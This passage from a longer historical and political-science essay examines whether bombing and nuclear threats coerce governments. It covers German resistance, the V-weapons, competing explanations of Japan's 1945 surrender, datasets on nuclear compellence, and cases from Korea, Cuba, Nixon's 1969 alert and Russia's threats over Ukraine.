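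A simple comparison could mislead, because the Allies chose their targets and large industrial cities may have had more opponents of the regime anyway. The researchers therefore used two methods. The first compared towns just inside and just outside the normal range of the American B-17 bomber, about 985 kilometres from its English bases. The second used the wind, since strong winds shortened the bombers' range and shifted raids towards nearer towns for reasons unrelated to local politics. Doubling the bomb tonnage raised the number of new resistance cases by about 12 percent using the first method and 4.8 percent using the second.

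The effect of bombing on resistance also depended on radio reception. A doubling of bombing raised resistance by 8.3 percent where reception of the BBC's German service was best, but had close to no effect where it was worst. The researchers suggest that bombers overhead confirmed the BBC's reports on the course of the war.

One study followed 352 of Germany's most successful fighter pilots. They shot down an average of 1.94 aircraft a month, but about 0.5 fewer a month after the first raid on their home town. After the raid they were also less likely to be killed or otherwise put out of action, which suggests that they took fewer risks. However, the study used birthplaces as home towns, and its data did not show whether a pilot's family still lived there.

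The study is good evidence that bombing lowered support for the regime, and counts against the common belief that bombing always rallies people behind their government. The percentages are rough, since most towns had no case in most months, and they apply to very few people. Even if the higher estimate held everywhere, doubling the bombing would have added only about 240 defendants to the 2,000, in a country of some 70 million.

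### Why there was no revolt

A chart from the American morale study, reproduced in Airminded's *How to break morale and how to forget a war*, lists four German countermeasures to the bombing: propaganda, air raid protection, relief and evacuation, and police control and terror. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey considered terror the most important. People who wanted peace could not easily find out who else did, and they risked death by asking. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence, and the number of death sentences rose every year of the war.

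The survey found that heavy bombing also made people politically apathetic and therefore easier for the regime to control. Overy goes further and argues that bombing bound people to the state, which supplied the bombed-out with food, shelter and compensation. This is compatible with Adena and colleagues' results, because people can lose faith in a government while depending on it more.

It was also unclear what a revolt could gain. From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, so an opposition could not promise to secure better terms. Many Germans also feared Soviet revenge. Only army officers had a realistic chance of removing Hitler, and their attempt failed in July 1944. Disobedience became widespread only in the last months of the war, when Allied armies were already overrunning the country.

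### The V-weapons

From June 1944 Germany attacked Britain with the V-1, a pilotless jet aircraft carrying almost a ton of explosive, and from September with the V-2, a ballistic missile. The V stood for *Vergeltung*, or retaliation. Nazi propagandists promised that these weapons would change the course of the war. But a quarter of German civilians told the survey's interviewers that they had thought the whole campaign was a swindle.

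Germany launched about 10,000 V-1s at England. Fighters, guns and balloons stopped around 4,000 of them, and about 2,400 reached London. The V-1s killed some 6,200 people. The defenders could not stop a V-2 in flight, and the roughly 1,100 that reached England killed about 2,700 more. By September 1944 nearly one and a half million people had left London. Many residents of Tehran also left their city under Iraqi missile attack in 1988.

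The V-weapons did more to divert Allied forces than to frighten the British government. In July and August 1944 the Allies used more than a quarter of their strategic bomb tonnage on launch sites, depots and related targets, when they also wanted to attack oil targets. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that bombing the launch sites before the campaign delayed the V-1 appreciably, but attacks on the research station at Peenemünde had little effect. By that summer Britain was on the winning side and had no reason to bargain. In July Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with poison gas in reply, but they advised against it. The attacks on England ended in March 1945, as Allied armies closed in on the remaining launch areas.

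## Why Japan surrendered in 1945

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, it had between four and five million men under arms, and no enemy had landed on its four main islands. Germany had fought on until Allied armies overran it, so Japan is the stronger candidate for successful coercion in the Second World War. Its surrender has influenced thinking about nuclear threats ever since. Historians agree on most of the events but not on which ones changed the minds of the few men in charge.

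### What Japan still hoped for

By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost nearly all its large warships. It had started the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and added about 4 million, but had lost almost 9 million. But the army still had plenty of troops, and its leaders believed that the American public would not put up with heavy losses. The historian Richard Frank, in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, describes their plan to coerce the United States, which they called Ketsu Go. They thought that if they defeated the first American landing, or made it bloody enough, the United States might settle for much less than unconditional surrender.

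The plan was plausible. Japanese officers worked out from the range of American fighters that the landing would come in the south of Kyushu, the southernmost main island. By August they had 14 divisions on Kyushu and about 10,700 aircraft available, many for suicide attacks. The Americans had expected to face six divisions and no more than 3,000 aircraft when they landed. They learned of the build-up from intercepted messages, and in late July General MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the attackers might soon have no advantage in numbers. In May, Admiral Nimitz, the senior naval commander in the Pacific, had privately withdrawn his support for an invasion.

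Japan's leaders also hoped that the Soviet Union, which was still neutral in the Pacific, would mediate. On 10 July they decided to send a former prime minister, Prince Konoe, to Moscow, but they never agreed on what he should offer. Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Sato Naotake, advised that the best they could get was unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved, but Foreign Minister Togo rejected even that.

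On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Proclamation, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces. Stalin had not signed it, and Chijiwa notes in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States* that this encouraged the Japanese to keep waiting for Moscow.

Any change of policy had to go through the Supreme War Council. Its six members were Prime Minister Suzuki, Foreign Minister Togo, Army Minister Anami, Navy Minister Yonai, Army Chief of Staff Umezu, and Navy Chief of Staff Toyoda. Their decisions had to be unanimous, so any one of them could block a change, and Anami could also bring down the cabinet by resigning. Emperor Hirohito normally approved what his ministers had agreed and did not choose between them. An explanation of the surrender therefore has to cover both what persuaded some of these men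 to give in and why the emperor overruled the others.

### Fire, hunger, the bomb and the Soviet army

On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 280 American B-29 bombers dropped incendiaries on Tokyo. The fires destroyed about 16 square miles of the city and killed probably 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least twice as many as died in Hamburg. By August the bombers had burned large parts of more than 60 cities. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) reports that incendiary raids killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days between the Potsdam Proclamation and the bombing of Hiroshima.

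American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping Japan lost. From late March 1945, B-29s also dropped some 12,000 mines in Japanese harbours and straits in Operation Starvation. The mines sank or damaged about 670 ships in less than five months.

Japan depended on ships even for transport within the country. Almost half the population lived on Honshu from Tokyo westward, while most of the food came from Hokkaido, northern Honshu and parts of Kyushu. Frank reports that the average diet fell from about 2,000 calories a day in 1941 to 1,640 in 1945, and that the government expected the 1945 rice crop to be more than a quarter smaller than in 1944. The worst hunger came after the war. In May 1946 the official ration in Tokyo was 1,042 calories, and people received only about 800 on average.

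On 11 August 1945, new orders made railways a higher priority than cities for American bombers. The Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated that about two days of attacks on a tunnel, the rail ferries and a few stretches of line could have crippled the railways, which were the only remaining means of moving food in bulk. Frank concludes that this would have put nearly half of the population in danger of starvation.

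The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the deaths vary. The Moscow Times' *Historians Rethink Soviet Role in Japan Defeat* gives 140,000 for Hiroshima and 80,000 for Nagasaki.

Hours before the Nagasaki bomb, the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. It had mobilised 1.5 million soldiers in the Far East, according to *Learning from Truman's Decision*. The Japanese army in Manchuria was too weak to stop the attack because it had sent many of its troops and much of its equipment back to defend Japan.

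### From Hiroshima to the broadcast

The cabinet met on the afternoon of 7 August. President Truman had announced that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic, but the army refused to accept this without an investigation. The ministers sent a team to Hiroshima and decided to protest through the Red Cross. Togo cabled Sato that afternoon, asking him to get an answer from the Soviets immediately.

At noon on 8 August Tokyo received word that Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, would see Sato that evening. Togo met the emperor at 4:40 p.m. Hirohito told him that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war, and that he wanted it to end soon. Suzuki then arranged for the council to meet the next day. At 11 p.m. Tokyo time Molotov handed Sato a declaration of war. Sato's telegram reporting this never left Moscow, and the Japanese government learned of the Soviet attack from a news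 agency at about 4 a.m.

The council met later that morning, 9 August. Togo proposed accepting the Potsdam terms on one condition, that Japan keep its emperor. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda wanted three more conditions: that Japan disarm its own troops, that it try its own war criminals, and that the Allies not occupy the country. News of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting, but neither side changed its position. In the afternoon Anami told the cabinet that the Americans might have a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next, but he still wanted to fight.

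Kido Koichi, Emperor Hirohito's closest adviser, at first accepted the four conditions. Konoe and others convinced him that the Allies would treat the conditions as a refusal, and Hirohito came to agree. Late that night the council met in Hirohito's presence. It was still deadlocked, and Suzuki asked him to decide. In the early hours of 10 August Hirohito backed Togo.

The message to the Allies accepted the Potsdam terms on the understanding that they did not prejudice the emperor's prerogatives as sovereign. Frank argues that Japan was asking for much more than keeping the throne, because this condition could have let the emperor veto the occupiers' reforms. US Secretary of State James Byrnes replied that the emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied commander. Anami and others found this unacceptable, and on 14 August Hirohito had to intervene again.

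That night a group of middle-ranking officers seized the palace grounds to prevent the surrender. They needed the support of senior commanders and did not get it. Anami refused to join them and killed himself. At noon on 15 August the radio broadcast the emperor's speech announcing the surrender.

### The case for the atomic bomb

The Japanese historian Asada Sadao considers the Hiroshima bomb decisive. He relies on the emperor's words to Togo on 8 August and on the memoirs of Sakomizu Hisatsune, the cabinet secretary. According to Sakomizu, Suzuki said that night that the bomb was atomic and that he would therefore give his views the next day on ending the war. Both conversations took place before anyone in Tokyo knew of the Soviet attack.

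Frank also gives the bomb more weight than the Soviet attack. According to Hasegawa, Frank cites a December 1945 interview in which Suzuki said the council had been preparing for a decisive battle on the beaches, but the bomb meant the Americans no longer needed to land. If so, the bomb acted as denial as well as punishment, because it threatened to deprive Japan of the battle in which it hoped to win better terms. The Nagasaki bomb also undermined the navy's argument that the Americans could have only a few such weapons.

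The evidence from 8 August is weaker than it looks. Asada placed the emperor's meeting with Togo in the morning, but Chijiwa points out that the official annals of Hirohito's reign, published in 2014, put it at 4:40 p.m., after the news that Molotov would see Sato. The two men were expecting a Soviet answer within hours, so they may have been discussing how to speed up mediation rather than whether to accept the Potsdam terms. Sakomizu's account is also uncertain, because the timings in his 1973 memoirs conflict with those in his 1964 version. The army did not share Suzuki's view that the invasion might never come, and Anami kept arguing that his troops could inflict terrible losses on the Americans when they landed.

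Those who credit the atomic bomb with the surrender often quote the emperor's speech of 15 August, in which he spoke of a "new and most cruel bomb" and did not mention the Soviet Union. Two days later, he told his soldiers and sailors that Soviet entry into the war made it reckless to continue, and did not mention the bomb. Neither text is a reliable guide to his reasons, because he was trying to persuade a different audience each time, and the cabinet had cut a line about the failed attempt at mediation from a draft of the first speech.

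### The case for Soviet entry

Hasegawa thinks the Soviet declaration of war mattered more, because it ended the hope of mediation that had allowed Japan's leaders to put off a decision. The council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, but it met within hours of the news from Manchuria and began to discuss which Potsdam terms to accept. Ward Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, similarly argues that Japan could still have tried mediation or a costly battle on the beaches after Hiroshima, but that neither was possible once the Soviets had invaded.

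Several officers supported this view after the war. Toyoda told American interrogators in 1949 that Soviet entry into the war had done more than the atomic bombs to hasten the surrender. The Japanese elite also feared that Soviet occupiers would abolish the monarchy. When Anami asked for more time on 13 August, Suzuki reportedly refused, saying the Soviets would take Hokkaido if Japan waited.

Some of this evidence is shaky as well. Toyoda was speaking four years after the event. Kawabe Torashiro, the army's deputy chief of staff, described the Soviet attack as a great shock, but told his interrogator that he couldn't say which factor had been more decisive. Hasegawa acknowledges in a note that Suzuki's remark about Hokkaido comes from a popular book that gives no source. He also admits that the Soviet attack's influence on the emperor is difficult to document.

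The military effect of the Soviet attack can hardly have been clear in Tokyo on 9 August. Commanders in Manchuria reported three infantry divisions and two armoured brigades when they faced at least fifteen divisions and eight brigades. That night Umezu told the emperor that Soviet entry was unfavourable but did not invalidate the plan for defending the homeland. Hasegawa replies that Soviet entry mattered for its political effect, because the declaration of war ended the hope of mediation however the fighting went. Chijiwa also thinks the refusal to mediate mattered more than the invasion, and suggests that events might have gone differently if Japan had learned earlier that Moscow would not help.

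Asada and Hasegawa disagree less than they first appear to. In a reply to Asada on History News Network, Hasegawa agreed that the Hiroshima bomb and the Soviet entry into the war had a cumulative effect.

### Military weakness and the fear of revolt

Pape argues that Japan's leaders surrendered because they no longer believed they could defend the home islands, and that civilian suffering mattered little. He attributes most of Japan's military weakness to the blockade, which deprived its forces of fuel and equipment. The Soviet attack, he argues, determined the timing of the surrender because it convinced army leaders that the defence would fail.

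This fits the emperor fairly well. By one account of the meeting on 9–10 August, he complained that preparations to resist an invasion were inadequate, and Kawabe concluded in his diary that Hirohito had lost all trust in the military. It fits the army chiefs less well, because they were still asking for four conditions after the Soviets attacked. They seem to have obeyed an order without changing their minds. However, Kawabe also admitted in his diary that he could not have promised the emperor victory, so the army's confidence may have been partly a pose.

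Pape may also separate military weakness from civilian hardship too sharply. On 12 August Yonai told an aide that the atomic bombs and Soviet entry were gifts from the gods, because the government could now stop the war without admitting that conditions at home were the reason. Frank lists similar worries from Konoe, Kido, Togo, Anami and Umezu, who feared that the Japanese people might turn against the imperial system. Nobody knows how likely a revolt was. Hasegawa argues that the leaders were prepared to sacrifice millions more lives, so the number of dead did not decide the matter. But hunger and bombing could still put pressure on the leaders by making them fear that the survivors would revolt.

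### Why August and not March

Japan did not surrender after the burning of Tokyo in March 1945, or during five more months of fire raids, which is strong evidence against the idea that civilian deaths alone were decisive. The raids did not end the leaders' hope that a bloody battle on the beaches would win Japan better terms, or their later hope that Moscow would mediate a peace.

The blockade also does not explain why Japan surrendered when it did. It had been tightening for months, and its worst effects on the food supply were still to come. It probably worsened Japan's overall position, which made a further shock harder to absorb.

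The bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack came in the same week. Sakomizu received a physicist's report on the bomb only on the evening of 8 August, so the three days between Hiroshima and the council meeting are not good evidence of indifference. Suzuki had arranged the 9 August meeting before he heard of the Soviet attack, so the council would probably have met anyway. Without that attack, though, its members would have had good reason to wait a little longer for Moscow's answer. Soviet entry therefore seems to explain better than the bomb why they began debating the Potsdam terms that day, although the bomb had already made the emperor and Togo more anxious to end the war. Even after both shocks, the council remained deadlocked until the emperor intervened.

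Hasegawa goes further and argues that Soviet entry alone would almost certainly have brought surrender before 1 November, the planned date of the invasion, and that the two atomic bombs alone would not. His argument is weaker about what would have happened if the United States had kept dropping atomic bombs. It expected to have seven by November, and he admits he cannot say how many Japan would have endured.

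The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability before November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or any plan to invade. If so, blockade and conventional bombing would have been enough to force the surrender. The American historian Barton Bernstein showed in 1995 that the survey's own evidence did not support this conclusion. According to Hasegawa, that evidence pointed overwhelmingly to the bombs and Soviet entry as the causes.

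Bernstein thought it far more likely than not that, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry on top of the blockade and conventional bombing would have led to surrender before November. In a later essay, he again considered an early surrender quite possible if the Americans had modified their terms and waited for the Soviets. Both judgements are hypothetical, but they at least take account of Soviet entry, which the survey left out.

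### Keeping the emperor

Japan gave up three of its four conditions, and the Allies occupied the country, disarmed its forces and tried its leaders. The Allies made no firm promise on the fourth condition, that the emperor keep his position. Secretary of War Henry Stimson's draft of the Potsdam Proclamation had allowed for a constitutional monarchy, but Truman and Byrnes removed the clause because they feared that a concession would encourage the Japanese military to demand more. Byrnes's August reply left the emperor's future open, but it implied that the emperor would still be there after the surrender by describing how he would take orders from the Allied commander.

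This ambiguity probably helped, because Hirohito and Kido feared most that surrender would end the imperial house. Hasegawa argues that they came to think the Americans were more likely than the Soviets to let it survive. An explicit promise in July might not have been enough, since Togo had just turned down surrender on those terms and the army wanted more. By mid-August Japan's alternatives were worse, so the same concession mattered more to its leaders.

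The Allies also benefited from keeping Hirohito on the throne, because they needed someone whom the Japanese forces would obey. According to FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), Stimson warned Truman on 10 August that if Japanese troops ignored an order to surrender, the fighting outside the home islands could amount to twenty more battles like Iwo Jima or Okinawa, which implied between 600,000 and almost a million American casualties. After Hirohito's decision, the senior commanders in China and South-East Asia did announce that they would not comply, and for several days the Allies could not be sure that the armed forces would lay down their weapons.

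## Nuclear threats since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki, but several have threatened to. Pape doubted that punishing civilians makes states concede, but he made an exception for nuclear weapons. Political scientists still dispute whether the power to destroy a society wins concessions from it, partly because they disagree about which cases to count.

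### Making the threat believable

In Pape's formula, nuclear weapons make C, the cost of fighting on, very large. The invented government described earlier valued its province at 100 and had an even chance of keeping it. If a nuclear attack would cost it 2,000, it should give up the province once it puts the chance of an attack above 2.5 percent, even if the rest of the war costs it nothing.

It can be hard to convince a target that there is even a small chance of nuclear attack. In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, since an attack could ruin the land in dispute. A state could still use them to punish its opponent, but doing so to win a province would risk sanctions, isolation and the spread of nuclear weapons to its rivals. A state defending its survival against an invader might well accept those consequences,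 but a state that wants someone else's province rarely has its survival at stake, so its threat is less believable.

Schelling suggested that a state can get round this by raising the risk of a war that nobody wants, for instance by putting its forces on alert, and leaving to chance whether war breaks out. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that leaders dislike giving up control and seldom do it.

Even a believable threat can fail if the demand is too large. A nuclear state may also struggle to convince the target that conceding will end the danger, because it keeps its weapons and can make further demands. Deterrence avoids much of this difficulty because the target only has to go on doing nothing.

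### Counting threats and counting crises

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested their argument on 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one or more states demanded that another state change the status quo and threatened force, in words or by moving troops. The data, which Sechser had compiled, exclude demands between states already at war. Some threats were joint, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

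Nuclear-armed states were the challengers in about 50 of the pairs and succeeded in ten, or 20 percent, compared with 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed challengers facing targets without nuclear weapons succeeded 16 percent of the time. Once the researchers controlled for military strength, the stakes and other factors, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states was no longer statistically significant. The data therefore give no sign that nuclear weapons help challengers, nor do they show that the weapons hurt them. With so few successes, a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed.

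Other researchers have found an advantage. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) found that in international crises from 1945 to 2000, nuclear states were more likely to prevail against non-nuclear ones, and that these crises were shorter. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. It argues that the state with more of them expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a higher risk of one. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from Kroenig's 2018 book, reports that in his data on 52 pairs of states, the side with more nuclear weapons was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

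These studies used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which records who came out ahead in a crisis, whether or not anyone had made a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85 percent of its cases contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union protested. The dataset lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets. Higgins and colleagues write in *Survivability Not Superiority* that Kroenig's result also depends heavily on how he coded the cases and which statistical model he chose. They found insufficient evidence that a larger arsenal helps, and concluded that the ability to strike back after an attack mattered instead.

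In a reply on the blog *Duck of Minerva*, Kroenig called Sechser's dataset new and untested, and said that some of its results implied that weakness helps a state to coerce, which he found absurd. Those results could be real if strong states demand more. Suppose a strong state demands 90 percent of a disputed territory, a weak one demands 30 percent, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann partly answer this by showing that 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands, but they don't show how much territory each state demanded.

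None of these datasets really tests nuclear threats, because they mostly record the outcomes of disputes involving nuclear-armed states. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found a nuclear threat in only six of Sechser's 50 or so cases with a nuclear-armed challenger. They found just ten demands since 1945 that were backed by an open or implied threat of nuclear attack. They judged that three of these threats had contributed to success: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969.

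Definitions can change the result even for a single event. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, because Iraq ignored the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and the United States had to fight. Downes and Glaser exclude it because they found no nuclear threat. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet Union told Britain and France to stop attacking Egypt and hinted at rocket attacks. Both countries withdrew, so Sechser's data record a Soviet success. Downes and Glaser record a failure, because the threat was a bluff and most historians think American economic pressure ended the attack.

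The Soviet threat to China in 1969 is the best evidence that nuclear compellence can work, though it won only a small concession. After border clashes in March, Moscow wanted China to resume talks about the border. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites, but China still refused. In August Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real sites. When this leaked, Chinese leaders ordered the evacuation of people and industry from large cities, and in October they agreed to talks without preconditions. They then conceded nothing in the talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann consider this a feeble success at most, while Downes and Glaser reply that the Soviets had only demanded talks.

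Like lists of bombing campaigns, these counts may miss states that gave in early, and the states that remain in a dispute are the determined ones. Downes and Glaser therefore expect threats to have mixed results when the target anticipated them, and to succeed more often when a much stronger nuclear power surprises the target, as in Japan. They doubt that large concessions have gone unrecorded, but smaller ones would be harder to detect.

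### Korea, 1953

President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later claimed that a nuclear threat had ended the Korean War. By the time the war ended, the armistice talks had dragged on for two years, toward the end over what to do with prisoners who did not want to go home. In the usual version of the story, Dulles gave the warning to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in May 1953, and Nehru passed it to China.

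The dates are strong evidence against the claim that Dulles's supposed nuclear warning ended the Korean War. Stalin died on 5 March 1953. When the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, went to Moscow for the funeral, the new Soviet leaders urged him to end the war. A chronology in the Sun Journal puts the first significant Chinese concessions in early April and Dulles's supposed warning in late May. The two sides signed the armistice in July. Son (2025) also finds that Stalin's death brought the communist side back to settle, and that American military pressure had not broken the deadlock over prisoners.

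It is also doubtful that Dulles gave any warning. The National Park Service repeats the story that the warning reached China through Nehru, but an article on History News Network argues that nobody delivered a threat and that Dulles invented the story for a *Life* magazine reporter in 1956. China may have feared the bomb even without a warning, since Eisenhower's government was considering its use. But President Truman had said publicly in November 1950 that the United States was considering using it, and China fought on for more than two years.

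### Cuba, 1962

In the summer and autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. When American aircraft photographed them, President Kennedy demanded their removal, blockaded the island and prepared to invade. On 24 October American nuclear forces went to their second-highest state of alert. Four days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

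The United States had far more nuclear weapons and much stronger conventional forces around Cuba. This superiority seems to explain the outcome of the missile crisis, but it is difficult to say which advantage mattered. According to Downes and Glaser, Khrushchev decided to remove the missiles on 25 October, before he learned of the nuclear alert. He expected an American invasion and believed that a conventional war over Cuba would become nuclear. News of the alert seems to have affected his terms. He first asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba, but when no attack came he also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey.

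Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He too thought that an attack on Cuba could lead to a nuclear war whose damage would far exceed anything at stake there. Fear of that war therefore led both men to make concessions, and Kennedy made his despite American superiority. His promise also gave Khrushchev some assurance that Cuba would be safe after he complied.

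Sechser counts the Cuban missile crisis as a successful American threat in his data. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Beardsley used the crisis to question how researchers decide which state is the "challenger". The United States made the demand, but the Soviet Union had changed the situation first by sending the missiles, so one could equally well describe the crisis as a failed Soviet challenge.

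### Nixon's secret alert, 1969

In 1969 President Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press its ally North Vietnam into a settlement. He hoped to seem reckless enough to do anything, an idea he called the "madman" strategy. That summer he warned the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, of "measures of great consequence and force" if there was no breakthrough by 1 November, but Ho rebuffed him.

From 13 to 30 October, the United States put nuclear forces around the world on alert. Crews stopped training flights, more bombers stood ready, and some B-52s circled over the Arctic with nuclear weapons on board. Nixon wanted the Soviets, but not the American public, to notice, so he kept the measures limited. He also did not clearly connect them with Vietnam. Downes and Glaser point out that the Soviets, who were threatening China at the time, could have taken the alert as a warning about China instead.

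Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not know the purpose of Nixon's alert. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, found that officials resisted some of the president's orders, carried out others only in part, and changed others to suit themselves. Moscow showed no concern, and North Vietnam made no concessions. The alert shows how easily a threat can be poorly carried out and misunderstood, but it is poor evidence about whether a clear nuclear threat would have worked, because the Soviets could hardly comply with a demand they had not understood.

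### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Three days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia put its nuclear forces on "special combat duty". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, studied nearly 450 Russian statements and actions and found that officials stepped up their threats after battlefield setbacks (summarised in the institute's *The Long Shadow*). In September 2022, with Ukrainian troops advancing, President Putin mobilised reservists, threatened nuclear retaliation and declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia.

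The threats did not make Ukraine concede. In November its army retook Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that Russia repeatedly did not carry out its threats, which made later ones less credible. China had also told Russia that it disliked such talk.

However, Ukraine's refusal is an imperfect test of nuclear compellence. Russia's threats were mostly vague warnings to outsiders, and in January 2024 Downes and Glaser still treated a nuclear ultimatum to Ukraine as a future possibility. Ukraine also stood to lose its independence, so B was far larger than in a dispute over border talks.

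Russia's nuclear threats seem to have had more success with Ukraine's backers than with Ukraine itself. NATO did not impose a no-fly zone, and in March 2022 Poland and the United States decided against sending Ukraine Polish MiG-29 fighters. *Shadow of the bomb*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts this with the Cold War, when the Soviet Union supplied large numbers of fighters to North Korea and North Vietnam while both were fighting the United States. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Transitions to Nuclear Intimidation* likewise says that nuclear signalling contributed to delays in arms deliveries. Illia Pavlenko, a Ukrainian general, went further, telling RBC-Ukraine that a covert nuclear threat in autumn 2022 led Western states to suspend deliveries, though he had an interest in persuading Western governments that such threats were a trick.

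It is difficult to measure how much of the caution came from fear of nuclear weapons. Western governments also worried about a conventional war with Russia, their own weapons stocks and the time needed to train Ukrainian crews. But they repeatedly discussed escalation when deciding what to send, so the threats probably had some effect. This fits the view that deterrence is easier than compellence, since Russia was mostly asking these governments not to take a new step. If Pavlenko is right, Russia also compelled them for a time to stop something they were already doing.

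The effect weakened as the war went on. Poland sent MiG-29s after all in spring 2023, and Western states gradually lifted other restrictions without suffering a nuclear attack. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, which covers 2022 to 2025, concludes that Western states resisted the intimidation but that it had some success in limiting military aid. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that the threats held back the Biden administration but had backfired by late October 2025, when they failed to intimidate President Trump.

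## Korea and Vietnam, 1950–1972

In Korea and Vietnam, the United States bombed poor countries that got most of their weapons from the Soviet Union and China. It would not attack Soviet or Chinese territory for fear of a wider war. For long stretches it was also negotiating with the countries it was bombing, so historians can compare the dates of the raids and the concessions.

### The Suiho dam and the truce talks

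By the spring of 1952 the front in Korea had hardly moved for a year, and the armistice talks at Panmunjom had stalled over prisoners. American pilots had spent months cutting railways that labourers soon reopened with picks and shovels. According to the US Army's official history, reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Air and Sea War, Mid-1952*, commanders wanted targets that would put more pressure on the other side, so they turned to North Korea's hydroelectric plants. General Matthew Ridgway had thought bombing them unjustified while they mainly served civilians. His successor, Mark Clark, disagreed, and President Truman let him include Suiho, a huge dam on the Chinese border that also supplied power to factories in Manchuria.

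On 23 June, 342 aircraft attacked the four main hydroelectric systems. The CIA's *The Yalu Bombings* (1952), a memorandum written two weeks later, estimated that these and follow-up raids had knocked out 90 percent of North Korea's generating capacity. The whole country lost power for about two weeks. *Report from the Embassy of the People's Republic of Poland* (1952), written in North Korea, describes industry nearly at a standstill, cities without running water, and people carrying water to the rice fields in pails during a drought. The Poles were allies of North Korea and were writing in secret, so they had little reason to exaggerate the damage.

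Suiho's generators survived because they were deep inside the dam, while the bombs mostly hit transformers and other equipment on the surface. In its daily report for 22 August, the CIA (1952) thought the plant might be back at its old output by the next day. That may have been too optimistic, because two weeks earlier the Poles had described the supply as limited and interrupted. The Americans bombed Suiho again in September, yet two generators were still running in May 1953. Some later accounts call the loss of 90 percent permanent, which is hard to reconcile with these reports.

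The blackout did not advance the talks. The day after the first raids, the chief North Korean negotiator, Nam Il, declared that such attacks could not change the communist position, and CIA analysts expected little net effect on the negotiations. The Polish embassy found people exhausted and hoping for a truce, but the ruling party was working to suppress that mood. Churchill's government narrowly survived a censure motion brought because Washington had not consulted it about the raids.

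Clark also sent more than 1,200 sorties against Pyongyang on 11 July and 1,403 on 29 August, timing the second attack to coincide with a meeting of Soviet and Chinese officials in Moscow. After that, with the armistice still eleven months away, the capital had too few worthwhile targets left for another big raid.

In May 1953 the Americans began bombing irrigation dams, which they had earlier spared for humanitarian reasons. Fifty-nine jets attacked the Toksan dam, north of Pyongyang, on 13 May. It was still standing when they left but gave way overnight. According to Korean War Online, the flood damaged or destroyed six miles of railway, two miles of road and ten bridges, and swept away crops and buildings. A second dam broke a few days later. At the third, the North Koreans lowered the water by twelve feet to reduce the pressure on the wall. From then on they quickly drained any reservoir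 under attack, which prevented flooding but lost the water.

The timing of the dam raids makes them a more plausible cause of agreement than the power raids, because the two sides agreed on how to exchange prisoners on 8 June. But the Chinese had made their first significant concessions within weeks of Stalin's death in March, before any of these dams broke. On 10 June they launched their largest ground offensive in two years, so their front-line troops can hardly have been desperate for supplies. In a critique of Pape, the US Air Force officer Simon Mace credits a two-year punishment campaign with bringing the communist side to terms. Bombing may well have worn North Korea down, but it produced no agreement for most of those two years, so it does not explain why one came in 1953.

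### Rolling Thunder

Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to October 1968, was the fullest test of the gradual escalation that Schelling had described. North Vietnam was sending men and supplies to communist insurgents in South Vietnam, which the United States was defending. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) draws on the Pentagon's secret history of the war. It quotes a working group that concluded in late 1964 that American pressure would have to work mainly on the will of Hanoi's leaders, and less on their capabilities.

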